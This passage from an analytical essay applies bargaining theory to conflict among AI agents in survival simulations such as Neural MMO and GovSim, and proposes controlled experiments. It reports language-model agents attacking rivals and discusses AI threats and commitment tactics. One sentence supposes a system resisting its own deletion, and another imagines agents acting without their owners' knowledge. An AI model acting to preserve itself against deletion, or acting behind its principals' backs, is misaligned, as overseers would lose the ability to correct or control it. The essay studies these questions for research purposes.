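Designers set the rules of every simulated environment, and peaceful results depend on those rules as much as violent ones do. If that dependence were enough to dismiss a result, no simulation could show anything. Real AI systems also act under incentives that people set. A company decides what its system is trained to do and which accounts and tools it can use, and competitors decide what they leave unguarded. A system that could gain by taking resources from a rival would be in a position somewhat like that of the 2019 agents.

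This reply answers the crudest version of the rules view but not a narrower one, which holds that the reward for killing in Neural MMO was chosen to make the game interesting and not because it resembles any real situation. Some real attacks, such as stealing a rival's computing credits, do transfer what the victim had. Others, such as knocking a rival's servers offline, only destroy, and the attacker gains at most from the rival's absence. The 2019 rules model theft, and they may do so fairly where theft is easy, instant and unpunished, but they are a poor model for most other kinds of conflict.

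Defenders of the simulation can also point out that the 2019 agents spread out across the map to avoid competitors, so the rules can't simply have forced them into combat.

The evidence that agents would rather spread out than fight is weaker than it looks. Suarez and colleagues say they made interaction with others unfavourable when they measured how agents explored the map, so agents that spread out were also responding to the rules. The 2021 version of the experiment has a similar limit, because the researchers switched combat off. Agents trained with a population cap of 4 lived 89 ticks on average and ended up about 8 tiles from where they started. With a cap of 256, they lived 227 ticks and travelled about 15 tiles. This is good evidence that crowding teaches agents to look for food elsewhere, but it can't show that they prefer this to fighting, because they couldn't fight.

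It does show that competition for food continues without combat. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert, 2025), which used the game later, shows the same. To generate maps that give two players equal chances, the researchers disabled the combat system and had two scripted agents forage on a grid of 6 by 6 tiles. An agent won by collecting five food first or by outliving the other. The agents competed directly but could not attack each other. In Neural MMO, scarcity creates the conflict of interest, and the designer's choice to enable combat determines whether that conflict can turn violent.

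### Changes of rule that would test the view

Researchers could test the two views by changing one rule of the 2019 game so that damage no longer moved food or water. If the rules view is right, agents should stop closing in on rivals, and kills should fall to about what chance encounters would produce. If agents still sought each other out, the transfer could not be the main cause of the fighting, and the more likely cause would be the benefit of having fewer competitors.

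A null action would let researchers measure how often an agent chooses to attack, as the share of ticks with a rival in range in which it strikes. When attacks are forced, this share doesn't measure choice. But even an agent that can refrain would attack often early in training, when its choices are still close to random. If those early attacks happen to be rewarded, it may never learn that holding back would have been better. Researchers should therefore also try starting from networks that can already forage and have never attacked.

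If agents could choose their targets, attacks on the neighbours with the most food would suggest that the transfer of food causes the fighting. Attacks aimed mainly at recent attackers would suggest something closer to defence.

Neural MMO 2.0 has all three changes, but comparing it with the 2019 game would not settle the question, because the designers also changed much else. Agents now play in teams of eight, can trade, and gain a point of combat experience for every attack. A fog closes in from the edges of the map and pushes everyone toward the middle. Some of these changes encourage fighting and others discourage it.

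A cleaner test would vary three rules independently, with two settings each, and run every combination with plentiful and with scarce food, making sixteen versions of the game. Suarez and colleagues trained their 2021 agents in one to five days on a single consumer graphics card and 32 processor cores. At that rate, one run of every version would take at most 80 machine-days, and a university laboratory could still run each version several times. The most informative versions are those with no transfer and a real option to hold fire. If attacks still rose in those versions when food was scarce, the scarcity view would withstand the objection that the designers had rewarded the fighting.

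## The view that capable agents would strike deals instead

In the 2019 version of Neural MMO, an agent can move and attack but cannot offer anything to another agent. Suppose an agent carrying 20 units of food meets a neighbour that could get at most 10 of them by killing it. If the first agent could hand over 12 units and leave, both would be better off than after the killing. Changing the reward or the food supply would not make this trade possible, because the game has no action for it.

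People who expect capable agents to strike deals think this gap matters more than hunger or rewards. Their argument comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon asked why states fight at all, given that both sides lose something in a war that they could have kept by settling.

### Why some division beats fighting

Suppose A and B both want a resource worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fight costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, A can expect p − a from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − b. A prefers any share above p − a to a fight. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, which means that A's share must be below p + b. So both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

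p − a and p + b

Suppose A and B dispute a resource worth 1, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A then expects 0.5 from a fight and B expects 0.3, so the fight would destroy 0.2. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that leave neither side worse off than it would expect to be after fighting, which here means giving A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A gets 0.6, each side has 0.1 more than it would expect from fighting.

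A peaceful deal need not be fair. If A would win a fight with probability 0.95, and B expects to lose more by fighting than it expects to gain, B would rather give up everything than fight.

Fearon's result assumes that each side has a true probability of winning, even if the sides disagree about it. It also assumes that neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share worth the gamble's average value, and that the sides can divide the resource in any proportion or make up the difference with something else.

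Fearon measures the costs of fighting, a and b, relative to what the winner gains, so the same injury counts for less when the agents are hungrier. If food becomes five times as valuable to both agents, costs of 0.1 fall to 0.02, and the range of deals both would accept shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.62. On this theory, scarcity can make fighting more likely, as it did in Gathering, but only if something else already stands in the way of a deal.

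Fearon rejects the common explanation that states go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose, because a deal could have spared both sides the losses. An explanation of war between rational states has to show what kept them from reaching or keeping a deal that both preferred to war. He considers three possibilities: private information that a side has reason to misrepresent, promises that a side would have reason to break, and goods that the sides cannot divide.

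### Private information and the temptation to bluff

In one of Fearon's examples, two players have $100 to divide, and war costs each of them $20. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from war and will accept no less, so no division satisfies both. But they cannot both be right, and two rational players with the same information should reach the same estimate of who will win. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, so Fearon asks why they don't.

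Capable agents may still fail to strike a deal because each side can get better terms by seeming stronger or more willing to fight than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B are dividing something worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6 and suffer 0.1 in damage, so it expects 0.5 from fighting. B would suffer either 0.05 or 0.3 in damage, and A thinks the two equally likely. If A demands 0.65, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its damage would be 0.3, and otherwise fights. The larger demand brings A 0.7 on average, which is more than the safe 0.65, so A makes it and war follows half the time.

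A could ask B about its costs, but B would claim the lower figure whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing. Fearon proves this for a model in which B can make an announcement at no cost. Unless A picks its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the announcement does not change the risk of war.

A signal is more believable if it is hard to fake. States mobilise troops or sign alliances to show that they mean what they say, but these signals can themselves raise the risk of war. Sometimes a side cannot send one without weakening itself. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated even odds if Japan attacked immediately. The Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and a detailed explanation of how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. An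 AI system that could break into a rival's servers would have a similar problem, since describing the security flaw would let the rival fix it.

### Promises that one side would break

A commitment problem arises when a deal both sides prefer fails because one side would gain by breaking it. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who trusts the other and is killed cannot punish him later. Fear of later retaliation could deter an attack in Gathering, but not in Neural MMO, where death is permanent.

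An advantage to striking first can rule out every deal that would hold without a sheriff. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and fighting still costs each side 0.1. A can get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by attacking, so it will keep the peace only if the deal gives it at least that much. B wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first, so it can get 0.5 by attacking. Together they would need 1.2, and there is only 1 to divide. In general, if A's chance of winning is f when it strikes first and s when it is struck first, a stable deal requires

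f − s < a + b

Here the advantage of striking first is 0.4, twice the total cost of fighting.

Powell (2006) stresses in *War as a Commitment Problem* that deals both sides prefer to war still exist in this case. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.6 if both attack at once, so that A expects 0.5 from such a war and B expects 0.3. Both would prefer a deal that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. But A can get 0.7 by attacking while B keeps the deal, and B can get 0.5 by attacking while A keeps it. A side that keeps the deal while the other attacks does worst, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma and neither can rely on the deal.

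The melee rule in the 2019 Neural MMO is an extreme case of first-strike advantage. When two agents are within reach of each other and a single hit kills, whichever strikes first is almost certain to win and loses almost nothing. Each would accept a deal only if it received nearly everything it could win by attacking, and no deal can give both of them that much.

Letting agents talk would not be enough to bring peace to such a world. An agent planning to attack would send the same reassuring message as one with no such plan, and a neighbour that believed it would be easier to kill. Gifts would not be enough either, since an agent could accept 12 units of food in return for sparing its neighbour, then attack anyway to get the rest. Peace would require a way to enforce promises, such as a program that removed any agent that attacked after agreeing not to. Weaker attacks would also help, because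 an attacker would lose more in a fight. Agents could also stay out of each other's reach, which requires no promise but limits where they can look for food.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often rules out every deal that two states would both prefer to war. European leaders in July 1914 overestimated the benefits of attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same military technology until then. Fearon thinks such an advantage usually only narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes the other obstacles to a deal harder to overcome. If so, a simulation in which one hit kills exaggerates a danger that is real but usually smaller.

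### When one side is about to grow stronger

Powell treats a first-strike advantage as a sudden shift in power. If A negotiates instead of attacking, it gives B the chance to strike first, and A's probability of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.4. He shows that the same mechanism produces preventive wars, in which a declining power attacks before its rival grows too strong.

In his model, benefits arrive in every period, and a war permanently destroys a fraction of them. Suppose that fraction is 20 percent, and that the rising side would win with probability 0.4 today and 0.7 from the next period on. The declining side wins today with probability 0.6, so fighting now brings it an average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the benefits in every period. If it waits, the rising side can insist on what it could then win by fighting, which is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, leaving at most 0.44. If both sides care enough about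 the distant future, the declining side attacks. The rising side would promise today to leave it more than 0.44, but would have an incentive to break that promise once it was stronger.

If the rising side's chance of winning increased only to 0.6, waiting would leave the declining side with 0.52, and it would have no reason to attack. So the danger comes from shifts that are large compared with what fighting destroys. If the model carries over to AI, small, steady improvements in a rival's abilities are less dangerous than one big jump, particularly one that everyone can see coming.

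Powell also describes wars that states start because deterrence is too expensive. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Similarly, an agent in a grid world that has to keep watching its neighbour has less time to gather food, and could decide that killing the neighbour might take less time than guarding against it.

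### Goods that the sides cannot divide

Fearon accepts that disputes over indivisible goods, such as a throne, could cause war, and he mentions the Spanish succession as an issue that might not allow compromise. But he finds this explanation less convincing than the other two because one side can usually pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery.

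Powell argues that indivisibility isn't a separate cause of war. A war over an indivisible prize amounts to a lottery in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting. Both would do better with a lottery that had the same odds and no fighting, but the obstacle is that the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, names just two sources of inefficient fighting that research has emphasised: informational problems and commitment problems.

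Agents in a grid world can split food, but sometimes no split lets them all survive. Suppose two agents each need 10 units to last until more food grows, and only 10 units remain. If they split the food equally, both starve. If they tossed a coin for all of it, each would have an even chance of living and neither would be injured in a fight. But the loser would starve if it kept its word, so it would have nothing to lose by attacking.

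In Masumori and Ikegami's trials without food, neither agent could last long without taking the other's energy, and nothing could make a promise binding. Bargaining theory gives little reason to expect peace under those conditions, even between rational agents. GPT-4o's frequent attacks in those trials are therefore weak evidence about what it would do where both agents could survive on a share of the resources.

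### What the theory leaves unexplained

Bargaining theory is better at identifying the conditions for war than at predicting when war will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads. If that is right, the theory can support the claim, for example, that larger first-strike advantages make fighting more likely, but it can't predict how often AI systems would fight.

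Scholars also disagree about how well private information explains war. Powell points out that both sides in a long war should learn a great deal about each other, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. He thinks commitment problems explain such wars better. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) consider the existing accounts of commitment problems incomplete too. This matters for AI because systems that could inspect each other perfectly might still fight if they could not trust each other's promises.

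### How AI systems might make deals hold

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) applies the work of Fearon and Powell to AI systems that might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It notes that bargaining between such systems could differ from bargaining between people because the systems might make more credible commitments, change themselves or build successors, and model each other more accurately.

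Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, an introduction published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) will avoid conflict by default unless at least one of two conditions holds. AGIs are systems with broad abilities comparable to those of humans. The first condition is that no alternative to conflict exists that all of the AGIs would prefer. The second is that AGIs capable of a conflict they would all prefer to avoid are not capable of avoiding it. The second condition holds in the 2019 Neural MMO because its designers gave agents a way to kill and no way to make a deal.

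*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues including Clifton and Leibo, lists information asymmetries and commitment problems among the factors that could lead AI systems into harmful outcomes. The two problems need different remedies.

To solve the commitment problem, AI systems might let each other read their code. Clifton describes a program devised by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where rivals would ordinarily defect. The program reads the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, they cooperate without an outside enforcer, and neither can gain by submitting something else because any change makes the other program defect.

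In practice, the code that a rival inspects might not be the code that acts. In Clifton's example, two robots play by pressing a button, and reading a robot's program does not prove which button it will press. Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, since two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their text differs at all.

AI systems might deal with private information by agreeing on a simulator that estimates who would win a war. They could then run one simulated war and give the prize to the winner, avoiding the costs of fighting. This is Powell's free lottery in another form. But the two sides have to agree on what to put into the simulator, and each may still want to hide its strength. Clifton reports a result from the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that when each side knows the costs of war but not the other's strength, a peaceful settlement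 exists only if those costs are large enough. If the strongest possible version of A expects to win with probability 0.7 and the strongest possible version of B with probability 0.6, the costs must total at least 0.3 of the prize's value, because a settlement has to satisfy both and their probabilities add up to 1.3.

AI systems could also be harder to read than people. Clifton notes that they lack signals that humans evolved, such as visible anger, and that a system's promises are credible only to the extent that others can understand how it works.

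### How the same abilities could serve threats

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can probably also bind itself to carry out a threat. In a simple case from Clifton, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5 if the target gives in. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The target will refuse if it expects a rational threatener not to take a loss of 2 for nothing, and a threatener that expects refusal has no reason to make the threat. But if the threatener has visibly removed its own option to back down, the target does better by giving in.

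When both sides can do this, each has a reason to commit first. Clifton models the situation as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A player that commits alone gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither commits, both get 0, and if both do, both get −10. The game has two equilibria in which one player always commits and the other always yields, and a third in which each player chooses at random, committing a tenth of the time. In the third, both commit in 1 game out of 100. That small risk would become serious if powerful systems played the game often.

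Two AIs may make incompatible demands even if they can see each other's commitments. In a later research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, each might lock in its demand before seeing that the other has done the same. Transparency can also encourage such commitments. As Clifton points out, a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

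The Center's preferred answer is a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs could make the demands they would have made anyway but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. Unlike many other proposals, this doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. But an agent might demand more if failed bargaining does less harm, and a rival that expects this may refuse to take part.

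The Center thinks advanced AIs would probably adopt such arrangements by default, but it worries that early systems or their developers might rule them out by accident, for instance by making a crude commitment that leaves no room for them. It also says, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas. This is a problem for the view that capable agents would strike deals, because systems that are good at many other tasks may still be bad at bargaining.

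AI systems also might not bargain as rational agents. Clifton suggests that training alongside other agents could give AI systems human-like habits. In experiments, people typically turn down an unfair offer even though refusing leaves them with nothing, and an AI that did the same would sometimes reject deals inside the bargaining range.

### Where the same predicament would recur

Agents in the 2019 Neural MMO have neither a way to make offers nor a reason to trust them. Many real AI systems will have both. Two companies' purchasing agents can exchange offers, and if one company breaks a contract, the other can go to court. Combat in a world without contracts is poor evidence about how such agents would behave, even if they compete for something scarce.

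Agents working for rival states have no court with power over both sides, and an agent acting without its owner's knowledge may have no way to sign an enforceable agreement. Such agents could still exchange offers, but they would lack a way to enforce a deal, and giving simulated agents a chat channel would not provide one.

Even without a court to enforce a deal, the threat of retaliation may keep it in place. That threat is weakest when the victim cannot identify the attacker or cannot recover, as might happen if a cyberattack disabled a rival completely. A deal could also break down if rivals saw that one system was about to become much more capable, because they would have reason to act first. If a system cared about its own continuation, a dispute over whether to delete it would have no obvious compromise, much like a dispute over the last 10 units of food.

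A survival simulation can reasonably model cases where nothing enforces a deal, but how often its agents attack would still depend on the designers' other choices, including how much a first strike achieves and whether both agents can survive on a share of the resources.

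## Whether fighting falls when agents can talk, trade and do more than attack

The three views lead to different predictions about what happens when designers give agents more options. If agents fight because they cannot make deals, fighting should fall once they can make deals that hold. If they fight because killing benefits them, a new option should matter only when it benefits them more. If they fight mainly because they are hungry, extra options should not help much while food is short. The obvious test is to add options to a survival simulation and count the fights. The closest experiments either use worlds where agents cannot attack or add many options at once.

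### How a short list of actions distorts the result

In the 2019 version of Neural MMO, Suarez and colleagues let agents interact only by attacking. An agent that would rather trade could therefore behave exactly like one that would rather kill, so the attacks can make agents look more hostile than they would be if they had other options.

Giving learning agents a way to trade doesn't reduce fighting much if they never discover it. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) argue in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that training by reward strengthens behaviour that already occurs by chance and is often bad at finding behaviour that never does. An attack takes one action, but a swap might require each of two agents to drop an item, step across and pick up the other's. If the agents chose at random among nine actions, an attempted swap would succeed with probability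 (1/9)⁶, or about 1 in 530,000, while one in nine choices would be an attack. Agents may therefore go on fighting for a long time after the designers add trade, even if trading would earn them more reward.

A short list of actions can also hide conflict. Agents that cannot send messages cannot lie or make threats, and they cannot easily agree on a common target. If they own no tools or supplies, there is nothing to sabotage. In a simulation with no attack action, the attack count is always zero, even if one agent starves the others by taking all the food.

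Giving agents a new option could reduce attacks while increasing total harm. For example, agents might stop hitting each other and start taking payment for goods they never deliver. Counting only attacks would make this look like a move toward peace.

### What later versions of Neural MMO added

In *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO*, Suarez and Isola (2022) added eight professions and a market to the game. Each profession makes things that others need, so agents have to buy what they cannot make. Sellers list items at a price, and the program transfers the goods and the gold when another agent buys. The agents they supplied for each profession followed hand-written scripts, so they are not evidence that learning agents would choose to trade.

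This market mostly helps agents that want different things. Two agents competing for the same patch of food may have nothing to sell each other, and trading with a distant agent does not protect either party from its neighbours. Agents can also buy weapons, armour and ammunition on the market. They use resources to make weapons, use the weapons to fight, and gain equipment by fighting, so a busier economy could make combat more common.

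*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a competition in which sixteen teams of eight agents shared each world with opponents controlled by the game. Agents could use the market and send messages, each limited to one of 128 values. Defeating other agents earned points. Peace within a team would be little evidence of how rivals treat each other, because the rules put teammates on the same side. The game-controlled opponents might draw attacks away from rival agents, or they might give agents practice in fighting.

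The competition report analyses market prices, so agents used the market, but the report includes no run without the market or the messages. Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural MMO 2.0* that even the best entries did not learn to use all of the game's systems, and that agents within a team specialised only a little. They think this is probably because survival is such a broad goal that a few dominant strategies always win.

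Version 2.0 therefore kept the existing game mechanics and changed what agents earn reward for. Researchers can write their own tasks, and the program scores each agent's progress. One example task in the paper rewards killing other players. Each kill adds 0.06 to the score, the first kill adds another 0.1 and the third another 0.3, so ten kills bring the score to 1 and complete the task. Agents trained on that task would have a reason to attack no matter how many other options they had.

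*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which each agent had its own task, such as defeating other agents or making money in the market. Agents could give away items or gold, but both winning entries switched these actions off. One winner, Takeru, said that giving was unhelpful in a contest that took no account of teamwork. The other, Yao Feng, thought giving was a poor choice in most cases, and also removed messages from the network's observations because they seemed useless.

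The winners took different approaches to violence. Yao Feng added a reward for inflicting damage, while Takeru tried to discourage agents from hurting other players and saw no significant improvement. Saidinesh Pola, who came third, rewarded agents more than fifty times as much for a gift as for killing an enemy. Pola's agents completed about half as many tasks as the winners' agents, but the entries differed in too many other ways to show that the gift reward caused the gap.

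Neither competition report compares fighting with and without the market, gifts or messages. Comparing successive versions of the game cannot isolate the effect of these features either, because so much else changed between versions. The winners' choices do suggest that adding an option can make no difference if players have no reason to use it.

### Transfer of goods

To make a deal that avoids a fight, agents need some form of talk to propose terms, a way to transfer goods, and enforcement to assure each side that the other will keep its word. Neural MMO's market transfers goods and enforces the sale, but a buyer can still attack the seller a moment later.

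Johanson and colleagues tested two ways of transferring goods in a world called Fruit Market. Apple Farmers harvest apples easily and bananas rarely, but they get more reward for eating bananas. The opposite is true of Banana Farmers. In the standard version, an agent displays an offer, such as one apple for one banana. When two nearby agents have compatible offers, the program swaps their fruit in a single step, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving its own.

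The researchers then replaced the offers with simpler actions. In one version, agents could drop fruit on the ground, and in another they could give fruit to the nearest agent. The agents tried these actions briefly and then stopped using them completely, whereas agents with the offer system quickly learned to trade. Johanson and colleagues think the main obstacle was discovering the benefits of trade, since an agent that has just dropped a fruit gains most in the short term by picking it up and eating it. To make that discovery, two agents have to resist this temptation at the same time and in the same place.

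Hunger helped agents learn to trade. An agent that went 30 steps without eating lost one point of reward at every further step. Without this penalty, trade almost disappeared, because farmers mostly harvested their preferred fruit, inefficiently, and ate it at once, so they had nothing left to offer. Farmers that could harvest only their own kind of fruit still learned to trade without the penalty, but it took them longer. In this world, the threat of hunger led agents to keep a reserve, which made trade possible. If they could also have attacked each other, the reserve would have made them more attractive to rob.

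The learning method also mattered. Agents in Fruit Market never learned to trade when trained with A2C, an older method used in much of the earlier work on social dilemmas. Only eight of the sixteen ever did better than an agent that stood still and ate nothing. Learning agents may fail to trade because their learning method is weak, so their failure is poor evidence about more capable agents.

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes a setting in which agents learned to trade by dropping and picking up food. Four agents, each with its own network, collected fruits and greens from opposite sides of a map. An agent earned 1 point for each step in which it ate both foods and 0.1 if it ate only one. At night, agents took a heavy penalty for being away from a campfire, so they gathered there with little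 else to do.

The agents trained at the campfire for about 45,000 rounds before they learned to trade. They traded cautiously, with each partner putting down half a unit of food, stepping across and picking up what the other had left. The researchers then took control of agents and made them cheat, either by taking the food without leaving any or by taking back their own offer. In every pair, the partner withdrew its food in time. When the researchers used an agent from outside the pair as a thief, they stole at least one item from seven of the eight pairs.

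Nothing in this world enforces trades, but trading works because each swap puts little at risk and the same partners meet again. Garbus and Pollack estimate that an agent loses about 0.5 points when a partner cheats it out of half a unit, and gains about 4.5 from a completed swap. An agent can therefore test its partner and stop trading if the partner cheats. This protection would fail if the partner could kill the agent during the first swap.

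Being able to transfer goods was also not enough for agents to trade reliably. With a weaker night penalty, agents stayed out to gather both foods and exchanged less. With no penalty, some agents gave away food they could not use, but hardly any recipients gave anything back. The campfire mattered because it kept the same agents close together for long periods, and many survival simulations have nothing like it.

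Agents in this world have no attack action, but one of the five main runs still produced a conflict. Two agents tried to trade while a third stood in the way. One of the traders left some greens for the third agent, which went to collect them, and the trade went ahead. When the researchers stopped the trader from leaving the greens, the third agent blocked the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft in animals, where an owner gives up food because defending it would be worse than losing it. The behavior also looks a little like a protection payment, and counting attacks would not detect it.

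### Talk

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran a test that removes only conversation from GovSim, the simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In GovSim, language-model agents share a resource such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit, so five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. Agents choose their catches in private, learn what everyone took, and then talk.

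The researchers removed conversation between agents for the four models that had kept the resource going for a full year in more than 10 percent of runs. Without it, agents overused the resource by 22 percent (21 percent in the paper's introduction). In most of the conversations, the agents had agreed on a catch limit that would preserve the resource. Models that chose a catch alone, with no group, picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time.

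This is good evidence that talk helps language-model agents share a resource, but sharing a lake differs from fighting. A collapsed lake feeds nobody, so even a selfish agent has some interest in preserving it. Much of the problem is working out how much everyone can safely take, and talk is well suited to that. An agent about to kill its neighbour for food gains from the killing, and talking does not change what it gains.

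The agents in GovSim could also check whether the others kept their promises, because the program revealed every catch at the end of the month. An agent that broke an agreed limit had to face the others in the next conversation. The experiment therefore doesn't show what talk would achieve among agents that lack this information.

In a separate experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The agents, all running GPT-4o, could still talk, but the share of runs in which the resource lasted the year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, a difference of only three runs out of fifteen. The agents' incomes also became much less equal. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to cut its catch despite its selfish instructions.

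### Enforcement

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extends GovSim by letting agents write laws. Agents can talk in every run, and in half the runs they can also propose a law as a short computer program, which the simulation tests and puts to a vote. If a majority approves, the simulation runs the program in every later round, so agents can turn a promise to fish less into an enforced limit on catches. A law might also fine agents that take too much, move savings between agents or remove a member from the group.

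Five agents each need 7 units of fish per round for twelve rounds, so the group needs 35 per round. In the first setting, a full lake can supply 50 per round. In the second, the supply falls over time until it averages exactly 35, and in the third it falls to 28, which cannot feed everyone. Rehm ran eight language models five times in each setting, with and without laws.

| Supply of fish | Runs finished with no starvation, talk only | Runs finished with no starvation, talk and laws | Average survivors, talk only | Average survivors, talk and laws |
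|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than enough | 52.5% | 75.0% | 3.12 | 3.98 |
| Just enough on average | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Too little | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With plenty of fish, laws seem to have helped. The number of runs without starvation rose from 21 to 30 out of 40, though this result is not statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Under scarcity, laws made no clear difference. That fits bargaining theory in the harshest setting, where no division keeps everyone alive. It fits less well in the middle setting, where the agents could have saved enough early on to feed everyone later but mostly didn't.

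Rehm also gave some groups in the harshest setting a shared reserve of 100 units, which they could distribute only by passing a law. If the agents keep the lake healthy, it falls short of their needs by at most 7 units per round, or 84 over twelve rounds, so the reserve was large enough in principle. Proposals to expel anyone almost disappeared, but only 10 of the 40 groups kept all five members, even though they had enough resources and a way to enforce agreements.

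These runs also show that enforcement can serve conflict. Agents cannot attack each other, but they can vote a member out. Laws that named someone to expel were the second most common kind of proposal, though voters passed only 1.6 percent of them. In a controlled test of one such law, 8 percent of votes favoured it when the preview named the person who would be expelled at once, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen in a later crisis. Rehm's main measure does not count expulsion as a failure, so a group that expels two members and feeds the rest can score as a success. In a version where the models reasoned at length before deciding, all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership.

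The laws could enforce limits, redistribute savings and expel members, so the comparison cannot separate the value of enforcing promises from the value of the other powers. Rehm does keep talk the same on both sides, so the comparison tests everything the laws add to conversation. The offer system in Fruit Market isolates enforcement more narrowly. Agents learned to trade when swaps were guaranteed, but never did when they had to rely on a partner's goodwill. But the offer system also made trade much easier to discover.

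### A comparison that would settle the matter

None of these experiments on goods, talk or laws includes an attack action. Masumori and Ikegami's grid world lets agents attack as well as send messages and give each other energy, and GPT-4o still attacked in most of the trials between two nearly exhausted agents. Messages and gifts evidently do not always prevent killing when nothing enforces a promise and both agents are close to death. Researchers would have to run the same trials without messages and gifts to learn whether those options reduce killing.

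A better test would start with one world and one kind of agent, then add one option at a time. Agents in the base version could move, gather food and choose which neighbour to attack, if any.

| Version | Option added to the base world | What fewer killings would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy messages | Messages that reach nobody | The extra action, or its description, changed behaviour by itself |
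| Talk | Messages that neighbours receive | Agents can settle some disputes by sharing information |
| Gifts | Handing over food with nothing guaranteed in return | Agents buy peace, or relieve the hunger that leads to attacks |
| Safe swaps | Exchanging goods in a single step | Trade makes a neighbour worth more alive |
| Pacts | Agreeing not to attack, with the program blocking any breach | Agents wanted peace but could not trust each other |

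The dummy messages serve as a control because adding any new action can lower the attack rate for reasons unrelated to communication. An agent that picks at random from eight actions, one of which is an attack, attacks in 12.5 percent of steps. Adding eight non-attack actions lowers this to 6.25 percent, even though the agent's goals haven't changed. With language-model agents, an instruction that mentions messages may also suggest that the designers want cooperation, and this effect would appear with dummy messages too.

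A final version should include all the options together, because some may work only in combination. For instance, talk might be useless unless agents can also sign a pact, which they might struggle to agree on without talking. Researchers should run every version with three levels of food, as Rehm did, to distinguish shortages that agents could survive by sharing from those they could not.

Testing seven versions at three levels of food takes 21 set-ups. If one option cut the share of runs with a killing from 50 to 30 percent, researchers would need roughly 90 runs of each set-up to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or about 1,900 runs for one kind of agent. With 40 runs of each, as in Rehm's study, they could easily miss an effect of that size.

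Researchers should mainly measure killings per meeting in which a killing was possible, but they should also count thefts, broken agreements and deaths by starvation. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a new option, such as talking or trading, prevented harm or changed its form. They should train some learning agents from scratch and others from networks that already know how to use the option. If only the second group stopped fighting, that would mean the option reduces fighting but the agents trained from scratch failed to discover it.

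Bargaining theory predicts that pacts would reduce killing most where all the agents could survive on a share of the food, and that talk alone would do little to reduce it where whoever strikes first wins. If killings stayed common when pacts were available and there was enough food to share, the lack of an available deal could not be the main reason for the fighting.

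## Whether the fighting comes from the agent or from the situation

A language-model agent is not trained in the simulated world, so whatever leads it to attack must come from the model or from the text it reads there. When several models read the same text under the same rules and only some attack, the rules cannot fully explain the attacks. But the models that attack may be more inclined to fight in general, or they may only have reacted to something in that prompt.

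The agent and the situation can both contribute to the fighting, because a disposition is a tendency to respond to situations in a certain way. A reasonable test of the agent's contribution is whether a model attacks more than other models across very different settings, and whether it still does so when the wording changes but the stakes do not.

### Two agents and no food

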